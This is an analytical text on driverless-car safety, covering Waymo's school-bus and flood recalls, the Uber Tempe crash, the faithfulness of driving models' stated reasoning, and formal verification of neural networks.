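The first incident that Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It considered earlier incidents likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

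Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while examining a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

School districts were keeping their own records. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, Topka (2025) mentions 19 documented violations in Austin. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls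 certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the fix had already made the cars "better than human drivers" in this area.

The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

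Some violations may also have happened before the August update. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May. If the first happened in May, the August software can't have caused it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, but it has not found that the fix failed. Waymo replied in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but not every violation leads to one, and schools were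 closed for the summer during part of that period.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mile-per-hour speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek, but nobody was hurt.

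Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, covering both generations of its driving system then in use. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it described the defect as a failure to stop for water on faster roads. The car had detected the water but responded wrongly, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

The company had no permanent repair when it filed the recall on 6 May. As an interim remedy, it had narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

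A month later, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta. Waymo said one of its cars, which was empty, got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued a warning and before the company's own triggers had taken effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). A journalist's Waymo taxi got stuck in water three times on one trip, and remote staff had to reverse it out twice (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo said that only one car in the city needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were held up for a while. It suspended service in Atlanta and, in the following days, in five other southern cities.

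Flooding was still disrupting the fleet in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. This may have been a milder problem than the one in San Antonio, because a stationary car that blocks a street is much less dangerous than one that drives into deep water.

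Like the marathon in the foil blanket example, floods are rare in the fleet's total mileage, but a storm can expose many cars in the same city to the triggering condition within an hour.

Waymo has also recalled cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA notes that the company again restricted where the cars could drive while it worked on a software repair.

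### A good injury record and a broken rule

The bus violations caused no collisions, and the car in San Antonio was empty, so neither fault added to Waymo's injury figures. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as Waymo's does, and still repeatedly break the same traffic rule.

Waymo's defenders could reply that the average matters more. Its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than expected from its human benchmark, while the documented bus violations number in the dozens and hurt nobody. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, as five apparently did in Austin on 12 January. If only expected harm counts, the faults probably matter little compared with the crashes avoided.

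That is a reason to keep the cars on the road while repairing the fault, but it doesn't make the fault acceptable. Children near school buses are unusually vulnerable, and violations will increase as the fleet grows if the fault remains. Suspending service at certain hours, as Austin requested, would have protected the children while giving up little of the fleet's overall benefit.

Both faults fit ISO 21448's description of a hazard in a system with nothing broken, but the cases don't prove that neural networks are to blame. Waymo didn't identify in its filings which of the faulty components were learned, and the bus fault involved a conflict between two sensible aims, staying out of the way and remaining stopped.

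### Evidence for a patch

Engineers can often reproduce systematic faults, which helps them test fixes. They can replay a recorded encounter with a school bus and check that the new software stays stopped where the old software drove on. Passing this test shows that the patch works for that recording, but not that it works for buses at other angles or in heavier traffic. The patch also wouldn't prevent a remote worker from giving the wrong answer.

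Engineers must also check that the patch causes no new faults elsewhere, as the August release did.

Measuring a patch's effect in road driving takes time. Suppose a fault caused one violation per million miles. By the earlier formula, n = 3.0 / λ, the fleet would need to drive 3 million miles without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the patch had helped at all, which would take about ten days at two million miles a week. Showing that the patch had reduced the rate tenfold would take 30 million such miles, or about 15 weeks. Waymo made its claim about outperforming human drivers about three weeks after it finished installing the fix. On these assumptions, even a perfect record over those weeks would have shown only that the rate had fallen by about half. Waymo had also tested the fix before release, but it would need to publish those results for outsiders to judge the claim.

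NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is also less damning than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. From the fix to the end of June 2026, the fleet drove well over 100 million. Suppose that there were 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second:

before: 40 / 18 million miles ≈ 2.2 per million miles

after: 60 / 100 million miles = 0.6 per million miles

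The rate would have fallen by 73%, even though most incidents came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out that the real numbers are unavailable because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. School holidays and closer attention from school districts would also affect the comparison. The statement still shows that violations continued after the fix, whatever their causes.

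Only storms test the interim remedy for flooding, so millions of dry miles driven since it was introduced are no evidence that it works. Within a month of the remedy, the storm in Atlanta showed that a restriction based on forecasts and alerts can come too late.

### Separate estimates for each situation

Estimating performance separately for each situation, as Herd and colleagues do in CUBICS, makes weak spots easier to find. Their test used a large collection of American driving images, and they counted how many of the people in them the detector found. For each situation, the estimate is:

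estimated detection rate = (people found + 1) / (people present + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards 50% when there is little data. For example, a single missed truck on a foggy night gives an estimate of 33% instead of zero.

| Situation | People found | People present | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65% |
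| Rainy, night | 218 | 375 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 25% |

These rates illustrate how an average of 65% can hide a rate of 25% in fog. The foggy images contained only 22 people, so the true rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%. The rates are for a research detector working on single images, so they don't show how often a driverless car would miss someone. Herd and colleagues suggest that a developer should either collect more data for conditions like fog or not use the system in them.

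The estimates depend on labelling each situation correctly. If someone mislabelled 42 of the people in clear daytime images as being in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector had found 27 of them, the estimated detection rate for those foggy conditions would double to 50%. Herd and colleagues found the same weakness when they deliberately mixed up the labels, and it was worst where data was scarce.

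Estimating reliability separately for each situation also requires much more data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000, developers need 300,000 encounters without a miss. If a situation accounts for one encounter in 1,000, a fleet driving normally would need 300 million encounters to collect 300,000 of that kind. Developers can collect them faster by seeking out the situation or staging it on a test track, but only if they have thought of the situation.

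Choosing the categories is therefore the hardest part. On 12 January, the school bus in Austin was stopped on a dry road in clear daylight, so a table divided by weather and light would have put the violation in the easiest category.

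## What it means to understand a learned model

Engineers can choose better test categories if they know why a car has failed before. Knowing this seems to require understanding the model inside the car, but people use "understanding" for three separate demands.

| Demand | What it requires | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Engineers can link every part of the software to a requirement | Safety standards and the assessors who apply them |
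| Diagnosis | Investigators can work out why a particular failure happened | Accident investigators and the engineers who repair the fault |
| Machine understanding | The system itself represents objects, people and the consequences of its actions | Marcus, Davis and Cummings |

A system can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A traffic light's controller is fully traceable but has no representation of a pedestrian. Human drivers know what pedestrians are, but nobody can trace a driver's decision to brake through individual brain cells.

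### Tracing behaviour to requirements

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to keep records that link requirements, code and tests. ISO 26262 has similar rules for cars. Suppose a requirement states that cruise control must switch off within 0.1 seconds of the driver pressing the brake. A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this, read them, and check the test results. The reviewer also checks which requirement each line of code serves, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. Engineers then check that the tests have run every line.

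None of these checks works on a neural network. Its code is a short program that multiplies and adds, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A weight of 0.137 may contribute to the detection of pedestrians, lorries and shadows, and no one can point to a requirement that makes it 0.137 rather than 0.140. Running every line of code also proves little, because processing a single image usually runs them all.

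Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, has about 10 billion weights. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need more than 300 years, and would have no reference values to check them against.

Developers can instead trace requirements to the network as a whole, as Pai did for the detector of airport signs. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* with SimLingo, a research model that drives a simulated car and accepts instructions in everyday language. They list functions such as processing camera information properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, then consider what could go wrong in nine situations, including overtaking and reversing. If SimLingo obeys an instruction to reverse into a pedestrian, an engineer can identify the requirement it failed but not the part of the network responsible.

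The greatest loss with a learned model is the backward check, in which reviewers trace code back to its requirements to find functions that nobody asked for. If the school bus detector in the earlier example had been ordinary code, a reviewer would have seen that it relied on the bus's flashing lights instead of its stop arm, but with a network, engineers have to discover this through tests.

### The Tempe crash

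On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software had logged how it classified her and the path it predicted for her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the error from these records.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
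|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

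The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. However, it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, and with them the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. When a classification stayed the same, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

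The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when she took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

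We can also estimate from the log when the car could still have stopped. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds if it doesn't brake. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been early enough, ignoring processing delays.

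Uber's repairs followed from this diagnosis. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported that, in its own replay of the sensor data, newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer software also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

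The published log doesn't show why the classifier kept changing its output. Engineers could still make the car safer by keeping the earlier positions, which made those changes less harmful. A diagnosis can therefore be useful even if one component remains unexplained, as long as engineers can see its output and read the rules that use it.

The crash happened even though Uber's engineers could have read the rule about discarded positions at any time. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risks of its software's known limitations, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

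### The same crash with a single network

Uber's software had separate stages for classifying objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's movements. Some newer cars use an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a planned path. If one of these cars had a similar crash, investigators would still have the sensor recordings, the planned path, the car's speed and any video of the operator. They could see that the planned path led through the pedestrian, but not whether the network had failed to detect the pedestrian, classified them as a vehicle or predicted that they would stop.

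Investigators could learn more by editing the recording and running the network again. If the car braked after they removed the bicycle from the images, the bicycle must have contributed to the error. However, they would have to guess which edits to try, and an unrealistic edit could change the network's behaviour. The fault would also be harder to repair. Uber could rewrite one rule, but the developer of an end-to-end network would probably have to retrain it and then look for new faults elsewhere.

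A developer can add outputs that help investigators, such as boxes around every pedestrian the network detects. These are reliable evidence about a crash only if the planned path depends on the same information as the boxes.

### Is validation enough?

Some people argue that a well-tested system needs no explanation. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Regulators still approve drugs because trials show they work, even if nobody knows the mechanism. On this view, regulators should treat a driverless car with a good enough safety record the same way. Waymo's low injury rate supports the argument, since it is strong evidence of safety whether or not anyone can explain the company's networks.

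Trials cover only the conditions in which they take place, but knowing the mechanism helps people predict what will happen in other conditions. Grapefruit juice, for example, blocks an enzyme that breaks down certain statins. Pharmacists who know this can warn patients about other drugs that the enzyme breaks down, without waiting for a trial of each combination. Similarly, engineers who know which shortcut a detector has learned can predict when it will fail. Trial results can also go out of date sooner for cars than for drugs, because a pill's formula stays the same after approval, while a car's software may change several times a year.

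Marcus told The Economist that people should be sceptical of current AI mainly because it isn't trustworthy enough, and only partly because it can't explain its answers. He called the search for explainable AI "a bandage" on the lack of sound validation. Explanations help engineers debug software they can't make perfect, and he thought demanding them for this purpose might be the best option until better systems exist.

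His priorities are right where developers can measure the failure rate. Where they can't, as with the rate of deaths, they also need engineering analysis. An explanation can support that analysis if it is correct, but can make it worse if it is plausible and wrong.

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, instead of relying on explanations added to complicated models afterwards. An explanation of a complicated model can't match it perfectly, because one that did could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

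Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. Her case is strongest for decisions based on a few meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. A camera image consists of millions of pixel values that mean little individually, and a short list of rules can't identify a pedestrian from them. Her argument still supports dividing a car's software into stages with readable outputs, because investigators can then inspect those outputs, as they did in Tempe.

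### Explanations that fail simple tests

A saliency map is a common way to explain an image classifier. It highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced the output, so an engineer can check whether a pedestrian detector responded to the person or to the background.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of saliency map by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so its maps should change completely. Some methods passed the test, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps as before, mostly highlighting edges in the image. An engineer who saw the outline of a pedestrian in such a map might conclude that the detector was working, even if it had learned nothing.

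The test is useful beyond saliency maps because it changes the model and checks whether the explanation changes too. Researchers now do the reverse with driving models that produce written explanations, changing the explanation and checking whether the car's path changes.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

SimLingo and Alpamayo are vision-language-action models, large networks that take in images and words and output movements. Alpamayo, which Nvidia researchers introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), generates a sentence before it generates the path, for instance that the car will move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. A record of such sentences might have helped investigators in Tempe, but only if the sentences influenced what the car did.

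A model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose its path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of models that produce both, warns that some generate the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. The text can then be a plausible rationalisation unconnected to the decision.

Researchers at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere distinguish reasoning that improves a model's driving from "faithful" reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. If the reasoning is faithful, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning must produce a right turn. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after additional training on 200 driving scenes. The training often made the path more accurate even when a human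 reviewer judged the reasoning to be the same or worse.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models and kept the camera images the same. A model might respond to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

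The table gives this effect as a percentage of how much the path changed when the researchers blanked the cameras. ORION and AutoVLA are research models, and ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision copied from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
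| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| ORION | 7.4% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. With Alpamayo 1.5, a contrary sentence altered the planned path, but deleting the sentence had hardly more effect than rewording it, which suggests that the model can plan much the same path without the sentence.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak, based on a comparison between altering one sentence of the reasoning and blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes nearly all the model's information about the road, so one altered sentence should not have as large an effect. Comparing the path driven after each alteration with the path the new sentence describes would be more informative.

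In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. They inserted false sentences while Alpamayo 1.5 drove along an empty simulated road. A sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 metres. The effect built up as the model replanned, and after 5.9 seconds the simulated car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. A sentence about a pedestrian put it 15 metres behind.

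These results are compatible with the table, since small changes in each plan can add up to a large difference in driving. The simulator probably also exaggerated the effect. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that the simulator's unfamiliar images made the model depend more on the text. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that conflicting sentences did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path at all, but tested this in only one scene.

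Both larger studies found that ORION's path does not depend on the meaning of its text. When Nguyen and colleagues took reasoning that had made ORION slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, the nonsense slowed ORION by almost the same amount. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much. Yet ORION's text matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did in many of their tests, so a close match between words and actions is poor evidence that the words caused the actions.

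The path Alpamayo 1.5 produces sometimes doesn't even match its text. Manalu and colleagues examined 155 scenes in which the text mentioned moving left or right, and found that the path ended on the stated side in 71, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 187 of 202 scenes. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because a car that moves slightly left around a truck on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. The researchers checked only the end of the path, so they could not distinguish such cases from real contradictions.

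A developer could check for contradictions while the system is running, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes for cars. The paper also describes a method for robots that handle objects on a table, in which the software simulates several possible movements and chooses one whose outcome fits the robot's written plan. These checks make the text a better guide to what the machine will do, but the network may still have chosen the action for reasons the text doesn't give.

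After a crash, investigators should treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis. They can test it by editing the stated reason, running the model again on the recorded images, and checking whether the path changes. Yu and colleagues write that spoken explanations help passengers understand what a car is doing and feel safer, but feeling safer is a risk if the explanations are wrong.

### What the models represent

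Marcus and Cummings also want the car to represent the world correctly, whether or not its decisions can be explained. Marcus told The Economist that a network might recognise an elephant from its wrinkled skin without being able to predict what an angry elephant would do in Times Square. Cummings argues that learned systems build up a scene from sensor data but can't use experience to fill gaps, the way a human driver does when snow hides part of a lane marking. She says they lack "any sense of causality", which they need in unfamiliar situations.

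Chembu and colleagues tested whether newer models can identify the causes of a car's behaviour. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked nearby. The light affects what the car does now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about these different roles, including what would have happened if the light had been red.

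Random answers to the causal questions would have been right 45.8% of the time. The best of 13 models, Nvidia's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model built on a model from the same family, scored 36.9%, and SimLingo, another driving model, scored 34.0%. This suggests that training a model to drive can damage its ability to answer causal questions.

Alpamayo could score below chance even if it has learned something about causes, because it may tend to give the same answer and the researchers marked answers wrong when they couldn't interpret them. A model could also respond correctly to a red light while driving but answer questions about it badly. Across the 13 models, scores on causal questions had almost no correlation with errors in the planned path (−0.1). But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship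 is still possible.

Changing the images is a more direct test of what a driving model represents. Manalu and colleagues erased objects cited in the models' reasoning for their actions, such as a vehicle ahead, and ran the models again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing objects, which is good evidence that this text depends on the camera images. However, the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

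More consistent reasoning may help a driving model handle rare situations. Foutter and colleagues trained a model with rewards for describing the scene correctly, drawing conclusions that followed from the description, and acting on those conclusions. In edited images of unusual scenes, it responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. This gives some support to Marcus's view that a better representation of the world makes a system more reliable, but tests on edited images can't measure how often the car would fail on real roads. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check and still choose its path without using its reasoning.

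## Proving properties of neural networks

Road driving, simulation and edited images all test a network on a limited number of inputs. Formal verification, the strictest guarantee that Marcus and Davis ask for, covers every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. Researchers can now prove some properties of networks with millions of weights, but writing down the property a driverless car needs is often harder than proving it.

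### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A program called a verifier analyses the network's weights. It may prove the claim, disprove it by finding a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or run out of time without doing either.

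Testing can find counterexamples, but it can't prove the claim if X is infinite. If an aircraft system gets through 1.5 million random encounters without a failure, then by the earlier formula, n = 3.0 / λ, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than two encounters per million. A proof would show that it never fails on any input in X. The proof would hold however often each input arises, so it would still apply during a marathon or in another city if the inputs there were in X, but it would provide no assurance for inputs outside X.

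### Bounds on a small network

Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and calculates:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5

The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. It is active when z is positive, and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

Suppose also that y controls a brake and must stay above 0 whenever x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The simplest way to check this is to work out a range for each step from the ranges before it:

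x₁ − x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7, so h₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7

x₁ + x₂ − 1 is between −0.3 and 0.1, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.1

y ≥ 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

These interval bounds prove that y stays above 0 but not that it stays above 0.7, even though its true minimum is 0.8. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.8.

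Splitting the range of x₁ reduces this error, because x₁ can vary less within each piece.

| Range of x₁ | Smallest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 (no split) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

One split raises the overall bound to 0.7. Splitting the upper half again leaves three pieces with bounds of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, which proves that y stays above 0.7.

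Random testing could easily be misleading here. The claim that y stays above 0.805 fails for about one input in 2,400, near two corners of the input range. A thousand random tests would have a 66% chance of missing all of these inputs.

Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has only a few inputs. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 input values, and halving the range of each would create 2 to the power of 12,288 pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split the network's ReLUs into their active and inactive cases instead.

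### Exact solving

Once a verifier fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can solve exactly. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

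The Reluplex algorithm tries to avoid checking most of the combinations. It searches for a counterexample by extending the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear constraints. At first, it lets a ReLU's output be wrong for its input, then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. If every case leads to a contradiction, there is no counterexample, so the property is true.

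In the small network, a counterexample to "y stays above 0.7" would need y to be 0.7 or less. Since x₁ is always larger than x₂, h₁ is always active, so only h₂ has two cases:

h₂ inactive: y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.8

h₂ active: y = 2.5 − x₁ − 3x₂, which is at least 0.8

Both cases rule out a counterexample. Katz and colleagues found that in larger networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

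### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers today start with an approximation and split cases only where it is too loose. They replace each undecided ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. In the example, the input to h₂ is between −0.3 and 0.1, and a line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph over that range gives an upper limit:

h₂ ≤ 0.25 × (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.075

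Substituting this limit into the formula for y gives:

y ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.85 ≥ 0.7

This is better than the interval bound of 0.6 because the verifier keeps x₁ and x₂ in the formula until the last step, so it can't give x₁ two values at once.

If the bound still isn't good enough, the verifier branches. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, bounds each case, and discards any where the property clearly holds. Splitting h₂ gives the two formulas above and raises the bound to 0.8, the true minimum.

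This combination is called branch and bound, and the best-known tools that use it belong to the CROWN family. The current version, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and carries the effect of each split through the network. It runs many of these calculations at once on graphics processors.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, but it works on networks of any size because it never looks inside them. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this majority answer can't change if someone alters the original image by less than a certain distance:

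distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the network gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

The developer has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is about 0.62. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, this distance would allow a change of about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel value.

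If a 0.1% chance of error is too high for a car, lowering it to one in a billion with the same 1,000 copies shrinks the distance only from 0.62 to 0.51. Speed is a bigger problem, since a car that processes 10 frames a second would have to run its network 10,000 times a second. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so a car that used the network's single answer would not have it.

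### The aircraft collision study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up the right manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

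The researchers could state requirements precisely because the inputs are physical quantities. They checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one.

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time |
| Similar conditions | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, disproved for 35 |
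| The other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | The network never chooses "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | The network chooses a strong right turn | Proved |
| Vertical separation is large | The network never chooses a strong turn | Ran out of time |
| Vertical separation is large, and the last instruction was a weak left turn | The network chooses "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Disproved |

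Reluplex also proved the other three properties. The successful proofs of the first property took an average of 2.7 hours per network.

The last counterexample in the table exposed a real inconsistency between a network and the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to the second property arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, which means the property was wrong.

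### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Their developers compete every year on a shared set of problems, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools solved all 186 of the standard ACAS Xu checks within the 116-second limit per check, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds.

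The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and the main track had 16 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 individual checks. The winner solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and disproving 1,182.

The next table shows the winner's results on five of the sets. The four image sets test whether small changes to the pixels can make the network give a wrong answer.

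| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per check | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
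| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16, though some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the problems unsolved for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

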